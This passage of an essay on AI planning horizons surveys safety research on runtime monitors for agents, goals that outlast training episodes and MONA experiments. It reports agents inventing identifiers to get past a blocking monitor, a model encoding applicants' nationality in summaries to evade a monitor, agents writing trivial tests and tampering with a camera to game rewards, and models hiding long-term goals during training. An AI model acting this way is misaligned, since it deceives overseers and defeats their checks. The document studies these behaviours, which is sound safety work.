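The estimate comes from a *Q function*, which an agent learns from experience and which predicts the total reward that will follow a given action in a given state. The designers added it to keep the planner from returning short-sighted plans. If the estimate were perfect, searching one step ahead would lead to the same choices as searching the entire future.

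In one of their tests, a planner that searched nine steps learned faster than one that searched five, but both eventually performed equally well. They describe search depth as a trade-off between how much computation the planner uses and how close its plan comes to the best possible one.

The fixed terminal values that fishery and energy modellers use differ from learned values. If a designer sets a price for each fish left in the sea, the price stays the same whatever later happens to the fish. A learned value comes from rewards that the agent received after similar situations, and it changes with further training if those rewards change. It is a forecast of later outcomes, so a planner that uses it takes those outcomes into account and is not short-sighted, even if its search always stops inside the verified window.

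This also complicates the behavioural test for longer goals. A tester who suspects that a planner gives up gains in the first 30 days for something later can remove the later gain and see whether the planner's choice changes. But the choice may not change right away if it depends on a learned value. A planner that has learned that a certain kind of contract leads to profit may keep signing such contracts after the profit has gone, until it has had time to learn otherwise. The tester could then mistake a longer goal for a preference about the first 30 days. To avoid this, the tester would have to retrain the planner under the new conditions and then repeat the test.

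### Step-by-step checks on language-model agents

The gap between horizon and window is especially wide for language-model agents, which carry out tasks through actions such as running commands, sending messages or editing files. A task can take hundreds of actions, but the check often covers only the next one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety rules for such agents. It finds that the most mature technique is runtime monitoring, in which a program inspects each action just before the agent carries it out. The program can't inspect actions the agent hasn't generated yet, so its guarantees cover single steps or short horizons.

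Checking a whole plan in advance would give a longer window, but the plan has to exist first, and most agents choose each action after seeing the results of earlier ones. Checking also takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the plan's length. If each step could turn out in two ways, 30 steps would have about a billion possible outcomes and 300 steps about 10⁹⁰. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions.

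Suppose an agent is reorganising a company's records. It deletes some old backups, which is harmless while the main database is intact. It then rewrites the main database, which is normally a small risk because backups exist. Each action might pass a check that looks at it alone, but after both, a single mistake could destroy the records permanently.

A monitor that remembers earlier actions can do better. It could refuse any change to the database unless a recent backup exists, which is a simple version of the safe end state. Agent-C, a system in the survey, enforces rules about the order of actions. In tests, it raised compliance by OpenAI's GPT-5 from 83.7 to 100 percent. Task completion also rose, from 66.1 to 70.6 percent, because when the model proposes a forbidden action, Agent-C makes it generate a permitted one instead.

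ProbGuard, another system in the survey, learns from past runs how likely each situation is to lead to a violation. In simulated driving, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead with no false alarms, well over the four seconds the car in the example needs to stop. But it needs data from many earlier runs in the same setting, so it can't warn about a kind of harm that hasn't happened yet.

Blocking dangerous actions one by one can also lead an agent to look for ways around the blocks. In one study that Dantas and colleagues discuss, a monitor stopped up to 94 percent of unsafe actions in simulated customer transactions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked them, they invented customer identifiers to get past the authentication step, then invented more when it blocked those.

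This resembles a check delaying harm, except that here the check led the agents to take a different route instead of acting later. The finding is weaker evidence about harm itself, since many of the failures were tasks that got stuck and never finished. Dantas and colleagues also rate the finding's certainty as very low because it comes from a single study of two fairly small models.

A longer window would not help if the rules were wrong. On one benchmark, language models translated task descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the results had the intended meaning. A verifier that works from a faulty translation can produce a valid proof of something other than what was intended.

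### A week-long policy that directs minute-long agents

In Dalrymple's early architecture, a top-level policy with a time limit of perhaps a week directs narrow agents with a time limit of perhaps a minute. Kolly and Segerie explain that the top-level policy writes the reward specifications used to train these agents, then deploys and monitors the agents. An agent might write code, move a robot arm or talk to a patient.

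The one-minute limit does not rule out harm aimed further ahead. Even if each narrow agent optimizes only over its own minute, the policy that sets its task optimizes over the week. That policy could break a week-long scheme into thousands of one-minute jobs, none of which would require an agent to look further ahead. Only a certificate for the top-level policy that covers the whole week would rule out aimed harm by the whole system during that week. The time-bounded optimization thesis, if true, would ensure that each part keeps to its own limit, but the whole system could still plan further ahead than the agents with the shortest limit.

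Certificates for the individual minutes may not together certify the week, either. A week contains 10,080 minutes, so if each minute's agent may use up to 0.01 percent of a full reservoir, the agents can empty it by the end of the week while all obeying the rule. Dalrymple's example of a safety condition that requires little understanding is keeping sound below 80 decibels to protect people's hearing, and this condition does hold for the week if it holds in every minute. Limits on the state of the world combine in this way, but separate limits on how much each agent may change it do not, unless someone also limits the total.

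The narrow agents train in detailed simulations of small parts of the world, while the top-level policy uses a coarser model of the whole. A side effect that crosses from one part to another could be missing from both. Kolly and Segerie list further limits that should help, such as confining each agent to one subsystem and requiring several policies to agree before acting.

Replacing the policy after a week does not undo what it has done, so the world has to be recoverable when the week ends. Dalrymple was optimistic about finding safety conditions that would hold for a few weeks until someone developed a better solution. Kolly and Segerie caution that relying on such a partial solution for decades could be risky, because the system would still have a great deal of influence.

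### Goals that outlast the episode

A neural network gets its goals from training, and the training process has its own horizon. Carlsmith distinguishes two easily confused meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is whatever unit the developers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the period over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training lasts from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can be much shorter than six months, but it can't be longer, because no later event can affect the training.

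Developers have to discover the incentivized episode, which may differ from the intuitive episode they chose. Carlsmith illustrates this with an agent that makes one choice a day. It can take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. If the developers call each day an episode, they might expect the agent to learn to take the 1. Some training methods do teach this, but experiments with simple agents have shown that others can teach the agent to give. Similarly, language models learn by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but training also rewards internal calculations that help with later tokens. Treating each token as a separate episode would therefore underestimate how far ahead the model has learned to prepare.

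Even when developers know the incentivized episode exactly, the model's goals can extend past it. A model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes might learn to want as many coins as possible in the next ten minutes, or as many as possible ever. Both goals could earn the same reward in training. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who care about what happens over the next trillion years.

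Carlsmith describes three ways in which such a goal could arise:

- A model may form the goal before it understands that it is in training, as with the gold coins. It might later realise that performing well will help it to survive training and collect more coins afterwards.
- A model that already understands its training may still develop a long-term goal. For example, an AI scientist might come to want to understand as much about the universe as it can.
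- Training itself may extend a short-term goal because a model with long-term ambitions has a reason to perform well now. This requires a series of small changes, each of which improves performance, and Carlsmith doubts that such a path always exists.

The main reason to expect long-term goals is that goals don't normally come with time limits. A model that learns to solve mathematical problems in five minutes might still care whether someone solves them later. It may also measure time in steps or words, which could be the natural units during training, so a limit of 1,000 words is weak evidence of how far ahead in calendar time the model cares.

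The main reason to doubt this is that training penalises a long-term goal whenever pursuing it lowers the model's reward. If a model given five minutes to solve a maths problem spent them writing a letter urging future generations to solve it, the model would score badly. Developers can apply this pressure deliberately by offering a model more coins later if it gives up some now, then training it to refuse. Carlsmith thinks this works best before a model understands its situation. After that, a model that wanted coins in the long run might refuse the trade to hide its goal.

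So training on short episodes does select against long-term goals, but only against those that have reduced the model's reward. A test based on sacrifices would probably miss the surviving goals too. In 2023, Carlsmith estimated a roughly 25 percent chance that ordinary training on varied, long tasks would produce a model that performed well partly as a strategy for gaining power later. The estimate applied to somewhat better than human-level models that have coherent goals and understand their situation. It is a personal judgement about one kind of AI, so it can't give the risk for any particular system.

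Developers may also want an AI to have goals that extend past the training episode. A company can't train an AI to raise annual profits by waiting a year after each attempt, so it may instead reward actions that seem likely to raise them. If this works as intended, the AI will care about profits earned after the episode ends. Carlsmith adds that such predictions are noisier than real results. A supervisor might correctly predict that a plan will make money in three years but miss the harm it will do to others. The supervisor then couldn't tell a model that avoids such harm from one that doesn't care about it.

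### The overseer's horizon

A more basic objection to short-sighted training is that it may not make an agent much safer even if the agent stays short-sighted. As with MONA, the overseer has to supply the foresight. If an overseer approves each of a grid controller's actions according to how much revenue the action is likely to bring in over the next year, the controller may learn to cause shortages, just as a controller with a one-year horizon would.

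Supporters of short-sighted training reply that people are better at judging actions than at designing rewards. Someone who didn't think to write a rule against causing shortages would still object on seeing the controller start to drain the reserves. A small error in a reward can make a disastrous strategy the best one available, but if the controller is trained on approval instead, someone would have to approve each step of that strategy.

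The reply is weaker for tasks beyond human ability, where people may have little besides predicted or observed results to judge by. Some supporters hope to solve this by giving the overseer AI assistance, so that it understands more than the agent it supervises. If the agent understands more than the overseer, approval seems to have much less advantage over ordinary rewards.

### Repeated deployment of short-lived agents

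Operators who run agents that last a day usually want more than a day's work. They will start a new agent tomorrow and another the day after, keeping the versions that do well, so their horizon is longer than any single agent's.

Suppose a trading agent runs for one day at a time. A version called Taker earns 10 and leaves nothing behind. Another version, Giver, earns 9 and leaves an investment worth 3 to the next day's agent. On any given day, an agent that counts only its own earnings does better to act like Taker. But the operator's results depend on how the two versions are compared:

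| Comparison over 100 days | Giver's average per day | Taker's average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Each version has its own account | 11.97 | 10 |
| The versions alternate in one account, starting with Giver | 9 | 13 |

The operator will prefer Giver when the accounts are separate, because each Giver inherits 3 from the one before. In a shared account, the operator will prefer Taker, because it collects everything that Giver leaves behind. The design of the trial therefore determines whether cooperation between agents survives, even if the operator has never thought about it.

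Giver need not care about tomorrow. It might just have a habit that happens to benefit its successors. The habit then spreads through the operator's choice because of its later effects, even though no agent considered them. An investment is harmless, but the same process would favour a habit of locking customers into contracts or weakening the auditors if that habit raised later earnings. A one-day check on each agent could miss these harms, and a proof that every agent ignores tomorrow would not rule them out.

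Carlsmith describes a similar effect within training. Suppose 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, a strategy video game, learning as they go, and the developers keep whichever does best in the final game. If agents could do better in the final game by doing worse in earlier ones, this selection would favour those that did, even if each game were a separate episode for the agents' own learning. Carlsmith notes that such outer loops of selection may be much weaker than ordinary training. Choosing the best of 1,000 agents supplies only about ten bits of information, while ordinary training adjusts a model repeatedly. Outer loops are therefore more likely to spread a simple habit than to build an elaborate plan.

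### Agents that reason about their predecessors

Short-lived agents might also cooperate without any selection. *Open Problems with Myopia* imagines a button that gives an agent 1 unit of reward in the current episode but takes 10 units from the agent in the next episode. An agent that cares only about the current episode should apparently press it. The post warns about agents that don't press it, because an AI that deceives its developers also gives up reward now to get more later.

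Suppose each agent knows that its predecessor faced the same choice and reasoned in much the same way. If it presses the button, its predecessor probably did too, and it can expect 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and it can expect 0. Philosophers call this reasoning *superrationality*. An agent that uses it will not press the button, even though it still cares only about its own episode.

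The agents don't have to match perfectly. If the predecessor made the same choice with probability q, the expected reward is 1 − 10q for pressing and −10(1 − q) for refraining, so refraining is better whenever q is above 0.55.

The argument that a short-sighted planner has no motive to cause later harm therefore assumes that the planner considers only what its actions cause. For such a planner the argument is sound, because an event after time T can't change what happens before T. But the argument can fail if the planner also treats its own choice as evidence about what earlier agents chose, since their choices do affect its reward.

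Uncertainty can have a similar effect. In another version of the example, any agent that presses the button after step 1,000 loses 10 units. An agent that doesn't know which step it is on will not press if it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that step 1,000 has passed. A real model might likewise be unsure whether it is in training or in use. It might then behave deceptively because the possible benefit in one situation outweighs the loss in the other.

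The post also describes an agent that can either take 1 unit and end the series of episodes or give up 1 unit so that the previous episode's agent gets 10. The agent might be a simulation that its predecessor is running to decide whether to let it exist. If so, deferring to its predecessor may be its best chance of existing, even though the selfish choice seems obvious for an agent that already exists.

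One suggested solution is to build agents with a deliberately limited way of making decisions, which the post calls "dumb decision theory". Such an agent would always betray copies of itself, never doubt which agent it was, and never turn itself into another kind of agent. Causal decision theory, which judges actions only by what they cause, meets most of these requirements but not the last, because an agent using it may see that it would do better with a different decision theory and rewrite itself to use that one.

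These routes require an agent to reason about its own copies in a way that ordinary training may discourage. One commenter on the post argues that common training methods push reward-seeking agents to betray their copies, but is still concerned about agents being uncertain of their own situation. This is unlikely to matter for a simple grid controller, but is more relevant for a capable model that knows it is one of many copies and can read about how the others behaved.

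*Open Problems with Myopia* also notes that an agent could have the short-sighted goal of not pressing the button. For any sequence of actions, some short-sighted goal would produce it, so knowing that an agent is short-sighted is never enough to show that it is safe.

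## Experiments on short-sighted and far-sighted agents

Researchers who experiment with planning horizons have mostly tested whether an agent stops pursuing an exploit once the payoff lies beyond its horizon. Fewer have measured the later harm that a short-sighted agent causes without having a motive to cause it.

The most direct tests come from MONA, the method that trains an agent on one step at a time and relies on an overseer's approval for foresight. Its theorem implies that such an agent has no control incentive over later steps. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this holds in real training, on two language-model tasks and one small simulated world.

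### An agent that writes its own tests

In the coding task, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fairly small Google language model from 2024. It wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. A separate copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered a wide range of cases. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

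An agent could therefore earn a high total by writing ten correct but trivial tests. The ordinary agent and the MONA agent received exactly the same scores, but MONA reinforced the choice of tests using only the tests' own score, whereas ordinary training also used the program's score.

Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds. Gemini was already good at these problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. Because of the length penalty, this program scored slightly better than one that sorted the list. Later in training, the agent's programs returned a constant.

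The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that neither agent saw in training. Both agents had tried the exploit while learning, so the MONA agent did not avoid it simply because it never found it.

The MONA agent had no reason to write varied tests either, because variety did not affect the score. It presumably wrote them because Gemini already tended to. If Gemini had tended to write narrow tests, MONA's scores would not have corrected this. The experiment therefore shows that removing the motive for harm can be enough when the agent's default behaviour is good.

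### Loan decisions and a monitor

In the second task, the same model summarized each of a set of invented loan applications, then used only the summary to decide whether to accept the application. A monitor, another copy of Gemini, read the summary and subtracted points for any reference to the applicant's nationality.

The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

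Over five seeds, the ordinary agent scored above this limit, although the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. It had learned to convey nationality through the summary without mentioning it. The MONA agent scored about 0.4. To confirm the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

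The researchers also gave the ordinary agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in training, the copy's decisions received nearly as much reward as the agent's own, so the summaries could influence even an untrained reader. By the end, the copy received only about half as much reward as the agent. The agent had learned to coordinate its summaries and decisions in a way that the copy could not follow, which is the kind of multi-step exploit that MONA is meant to prevent.

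A mistake in one run helps to explain the evasion. The researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent gained points for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed nationality only indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. *Do models say what they learn?* trained a smaller open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on similar loan decisions to see whether its written reasoning would include the criteria it had learned, but did not compare short and long horizons.

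### Varying the horizon in a small world

The language-model tasks have only two steps, so they can't test intermediate horizons. Farquhar and colleagues tested these in Camera Dropbox, a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent gains 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box falling in, so the intended solution earns a little under 1 point. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole, which earns nearly 2 points.

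The researchers based the overseer's approval on the long-term value of each position for an agent that behaves as intended. They could make this approval less accurate by adding random errors. They then trained agents with optimisation horizons ranging from one step to the full 50-step episode.

With accurate approval, one-step agents solved the task as intended. As the horizon grew, agents blocked the camera from more and more of the starting positions. With inaccurate approval, the behaviour passed through three stages:

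| Horizon | Typical behaviour with inaccurate approval |
|---|---|
| Short | Fails to complete the task |
| Intermediate | Pushes one box into the hole, as intended |
| Long | Blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes |

Even with large errors in the approval, the researchers could find a horizon that gave good performance and no tampering. When they removed the approval entirely, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, but they still tampered less than agents with very inaccurate approval.

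In another version, the boxes were partly transparent, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could be before tampering appeared. This result is the clearest experimental support for the argument that aimed harm requires a horizon that reaches the payoff. One practical problem is that a designer who wants the longest safe horizon has to know how many steps the shortest exploit takes.

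The researchers repeated the comparison with neural networks, using one-step MONA and ordinary training over the full episode. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reports the final rates from their published result files:

| Training | Tampers with the camera | Behaves as intended | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

These figures confirm what the original team recorded, but they aren't an independent replication, which would require retraining the networks at full length.

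Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from a network that always tampered, and it learned to stop in about as many steps as a new network needed to learn the task. MONA therefore changes which behaviour is rewarded as well as what the agent tries. In this task, however, the approval favoured the intended solution. The test-writing score in the coding task did not favour good coverage, so that experiment is weaker evidence on whether MONA could correct a bad habit.

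A further experiment found no difference between ordinary training and MONA. Two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each could outbid the other in exactly half of them. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, which requires planning across auctions. The agents tried various ways of colluding but always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. A long horizon makes such an exploit worthwhile, but training may still not produce it. The researchers suspect that training was too difficult because the episodes were long and both agents were learning at once.

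### Exploits that fit into one step

MONA does not remove the incentive for exploits that earn reward in the same step the agent carries them out. In the coding task, for example, the agent can write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, without having prepared for this when it wrote the tests. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps short enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately, because exploits within one step are often easier to detect. For a highly capable agent, those steps might have to be very short.

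Recent work suggests that one-step exploits matter a great deal for current language models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a language model on whole conversations with a simulated user. A reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the training reward was the average of these scores. The language model exploited the same weaknesses it had found when trained on single replies, for example by asking several questions at once or framing questions as a choice of options.

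These tricks raise the score of the reply that contains them, so training on one reply at a time would not remove them. The study did not limit the model's horizon within the longer conversations, so it can't show whether some additional exploits depended on planning ahead. But it does show that giving a model several turns to plan over doesn't necessarily change which exploits it learns first. If an exploit of this kind also does harm after the conversation, a short training horizon won't prevent that harm.

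*SpecBench* (2026) tests coding agents on tasks that take many steps. On the Kernel-Bench benchmark, three models exploited the scoring in 70.5 to 84 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did so most often and GPT-5.1-Codex least often, but GPT-5.1-Codex had the largest gaps between measured and real performance. Asking the agents to review their own work reduced exploits on Kernel-Bench only under a narrow range of settings, and did not reliably reduce them on another benchmark.

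The gap between measured and real performance grew as the agents had more steps. But a step budget is different from a planning horizon. Even an agent that looks only one step ahead will try more things in 100 steps than in ten, and may find more flaws in the scoring. The result is therefore at least as relevant to the danger of thorough search as to the danger of long planning horizons.

### Approval based on results

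Multi-step exploits can also return while the agent is still trained on one step at a time. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with another version of the loan task. They approved summaries by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision, then rewarded the agent according to the result. The agent soon learned to write summaries that led the copy to use nationality.

The MONA agent in this version was as short-sighted as before, but the later decision now affected its score. The copy was frozen, so the agent could not coordinate with its own future training, but it could still learn how the copy responded and take advantage of that.

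An overseer who predicts results without observing them might avoid this, but the predictions have to be accurate enough to make the agent useful. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* took a first step towards testing such an overseer. It trained two simple classifiers on examples of the agent's behaviour, one to predict whether the agent would behave as intended and the other whether it would tamper. The approval score was the difference between the two probabilities.

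In the best run with calibrated classifiers, the agent never tampered with the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. The absence of tampering is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to tamper. The follow-up tested horizons of one and four steps and ran most configurations only once. It trained its agents for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Longer training might make these agents more useful or bring the tampering back.

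MONA's strongest gridworld results come from an overseer with nearly perfect knowledge of the right behaviour, and it fails when the overseer copies the results of bad behaviour. Real overseers will usually fall between these two, and how well MONA works with them is still the most important open practical question about it.

### Learners that are less short-sighted than they seem

The MONA experiments control the horizon by limiting which rewards affect each step. Earlier work had found that other parts of training can undo such a limit. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can raise their future scores by changing the data they will see. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by making its users more predictable.

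They built two "unit tests", which are tasks simple enough to show whether a learner takes advantage of such an opportunity. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. A short-sighted learner should not give up accuracy in this round to gain accuracy in the next.

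The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous choice. Its reward in each round is as follows:

| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent was supposed to consider only the current round's reward. It passed the test if it learned to defect. Cooperation was a sign that the agent was acting for the future against its designers' intent, even though most stories about this game treat cooperation as a good outcome.

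Ordinary learners nearly always passed both tests. Many failed when the researchers added *population-based training*, which trains a group of learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Failures were more common with large groups and short intervals. A large group is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and frequent selection gives that learner more chances to be copied.

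There seem to be two separate reasons for this. One is that the selection process can cover a longer period than each learner does. The researchers tested this by replacing population-based training with an outer process that adjusted learners to raise their total reward over the last T rounds. The learners cooperated when T was greater than one but not when T was one.

The other reason is that an agent's present and past choices are correlated. An agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its current reward tends to be higher. Population-based training can select on this correlation even when it compares learners over a single round.

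A simpler learner can do the same without any selection. Krueger and colleagues tried *Q-learning*, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the value of each action. The agent chose a random action 10 percent of the time and otherwise chose the action with the highest estimate. Even with a discount factor of zero, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs.

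The rewards in the table explain how this can happen. Suppose the agent tends to repeat its choices. Most of its defections then follow another defection and earn −0.5, while most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0. The agent can't see its previous choice, so it may conclude that the two actions are about equally good, even though defecting would earn more in any particular round. This resembles the reasoning of an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its predecessor's, but it requires no reasoning about predecessors.

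As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every round. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner arrives next, and gains no advantage over its rivals. The trading agents in a shared account show the same effect, since the version that leaves an investment behind loses out to the version that collects it.

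Context swapping reduced far-sighted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners in both unit tests. Some remained in one of the hardest cases, with ten learners and selection after every round, where the agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. These tasks are tiny, and the failures involved cooperation between rounds rather than elaborate schemes. But they are strong evidence against assuming that a discount factor of zero makes a learner short-sighted, because one well-designed counterexample is enough to refute that assumption.

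### Simulated recommenders that change their users

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Each time the recommender put an article at the top of the page, the user's interest in the article's topic grew. Users became more likely to return if they liked the top article and less likely if they disliked it. The recommender learned to predict clicks, with or without population-based training. Each version ran 20 times.

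Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and more. The mix of users changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps the audience was typically a single type of user. The additional change appeared only in recommenders more than 60 percent accurate. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training.

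Context swapping did not work in this simulation, so passing the unit tests was not enough to show that a remedy would help in a more complicated setting. The ordinary recommender also changed its audience, because the researchers built the simulation so that any recommendation would have some effect. That part of the change is a side effect of a system whose objective covers only the next click. Population-based training increased the change by favouring learners that benefited from it.

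*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short-sighted and far-sighted recommenders more directly. Its simulated users adapted their preferences to the content they expected to see. Users with certain preferences made more predictable choices, which allowed a recommender to engage them more. A far-sighted recommender could therefore increase later engagement by moving users towards those preferences, while a short-sighted one had no incentive to do so because it optimized only engagement in the current step.

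The far-sighted recommender drove users strongly towards one set of preferences. The short-sighted recommender moved them in the same direction, but by much less. To measure the change, the researchers took the content that users chose and calculated how engaging it would have been under two other sets of preferences. One was what the users liked at the start. The other was what they would have come to like if a system had shown them content at random. The scores below are averages over 1,000 simulated users' histories:

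| Recommender | Engagement at the time | Judged by original preferences | Judged by preferences under random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Judged by users' original preferences, the content lost 3.72 points under the short-sighted recommender and 7.57 under the far-sighted one. By this measure, removing the incentive to change users prevented about half of the change. The exact share would differ in another simulation, but the remaining change is a clear example of a later effect that the short-sighted recommender's objective does not count.

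The penalty in the last two rows raises a recommender's score when its content would also appeal to users under the two other sets of preferences. It helped both systems, but the far-sighted one more. With it, the far-sighted system scored lowest for engagement at the time but best by both other measures. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a short-sighted system follows even the improved objective greedily, which leads to somewhat arbitrary behaviour. A far-sighted system can choose content now that keeps the penalty low later. Far-sightedness was harmful when the objective ignored changes in preferences and useful when it counted them, which fits the formal analysis in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

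In practice, designers would have to estimate the penalty, because they can't observe people's preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 histories of simulated users' choices and used it to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender. Its estimates were sometimes far from the truth, but the far-sighted system with the penalty still scored higher on them than the one without it. Training with the estimates worked nearly as well as training on the simulated users.

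The users were all simulated, and the researchers chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would gain by manipulating them. Real people's preferences also change for good reasons, such as learning something new. The size of the drift in the simulation is therefore weak evidence of how much a real platform changes its users. The experiment does show that drift can continue after designers remove the long-term incentive for it, even in a setting built to study that incentive.

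### Harm after a time-limited check

In all of MONA's successful experiments, the exploit earns its reward later. Writing trivial tests helps the agent because they make the program's task easier, and blocking the camera helps because the agent can then score twice. The experiments are good evidence that shortening the horizon can prevent aimed harm. None of the results measure anything that happens after the last reward, so they can't show how much damage a short-sighted agent leaves behind. They also can't show whether an agent has goals that extend beyond the episode.

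The recommender experiments measure effects that a short-sighted system ignores, but they include no check that would reject a harmful plan. None of the studies described here combines a time-limited check with a measurement of the harm that follows it. They therefore don't directly test whether the check delays harm, which is central to the dispute about verified windows.

The loan task comes closest, because its monitor examines only the first step and the unfair decision follows in the second. But the monitor subtracts points instead of blocking the summary, and the ordinary agent counts the reward from the second step, so this is aimed harm. The agent also behaved much the same way when the sign was reversed and the monitor rewarded openness, which suggests that the monitor did not cause the agent to hide its use of nationality.

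A small experiment could test this, using a task in which profitable plans do harm at different times, a checker that rejects plans with harm before a fixed step, and a record of what happens after that step. If researchers removed the check, any harm it had delayed would happen earlier. If they instead shortened the planner's horizon to the end of the checked window, purely aimed harm would disappear, except where plans tied. Harm that neither change affected would be incidental. Repeating the test with stronger planners would show whether they find more plans whose harm begins just after the window ends, as the controller with the adjustable transformer load would.

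## Later harms from deployed systems with short horizons

For some deployed systems, people know how far ahead the objective extends because they wrote it. If such a system causes harm after that point, a longer-term goal probably doesn't explain the harm, and in some cases can't. Early chess programs are the clearest case. Recommender systems and coding agents affect far more people, but it is harder to be sure what they optimise.

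### Chess programs and the horizon effect

A chess program of the 1960s or 1970s looked ahead a fixed number of half-moves (single moves by one player). It scored the position at the end of each line of play, largely by counting pieces, and chose the move that led to the best score against good replies. Nothing beyond the end of the search could affect its choice.

Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named the errors that result the *horizon effect*. Berliner was a computer scientist and a former world champion at correspondence chess. The fuller account in Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, includes a position in which White is about to lose a bishop. A black pawn attacks it, and if it retreats, a second black pawn can advance and trap it. A program that searches three half-moves compares two plans:

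| White's plan | Position after three half-moves | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat the bishop at once | The bishop is trapped | White loses the bishop |
| Give up a pawn, then retreat the bishop | White is a pawn down, but the bishop looks safe | White loses the bishop as well as the pawn |

In the second plan, White pushes a pawn to attack a knight, Black captures the pawn, and then White retreats the bishop. These moves use up all three half-moves of the search, so the program misses the advance that traps the bishop, which is now the fourth, and gives up the pawn. On its next turn, the search reaches further into the game and finds the loss of the bishop again, so the program trades a rook for a less valuable piece to push the loss beyond the search again. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

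The program has no goal beyond the third half-move, because losing the bishop after that does not affect its score. It picks plans that lose the bishop late because the score penalizes plans that lose it early. The scoring function acts as a time-limited check, and the result closely resembles harm delayed by a check.

Unlike the controller that runs its transformer slightly cooler, the chess program increases its losses by delaying. White would have lost the bishop anyway, but it loses the pawn and the rook only because of the delay. A planner with a short horizon can therefore add new harm to the harm it postpones.

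By its own score, the program sacrifices nothing when it gives up a pawn, because being a pawn down after three half-moves is better than losing a bishop. A tester who didn't know how far the program searched could easily mistake this for a long-term plan, since giving something up now for a later gain would suggest a longer goal.

Berliner also described a *positive horizon effect*, in which a program takes a benefit too early. In one example, White has a pawn close to becoming a queen and could force it through safely with two quiet bishop moves. A three-half-move search doesn't reach that far, so the program pushes the pawn immediately, and Black can give up a knight to remove it. White is still ahead, but winning is much harder. This resembles the planner that harvests all its fish before the deadline, since the program's search doesn't count advantages that arrive after the horizon.

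An opponent can deliberately exploit a short horizon. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), a translation of a 1983 article, describes a trick against a popular chess computer of that year. White could capture a trapped knight but would then lose the game to Black's pawns. So White leaves the knight alone and keeps threatening it. The computer, playing Black, gives up one pawn after another to postpone the capture, until it no longer has enough left to win. It looks only a few moves ahead, while its opponent has a plan for the whole game. Proving that a planner is short-sighted therefore doesn't rule out deliberate harm by someone else who understands its limits.

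### Searching further where it matters

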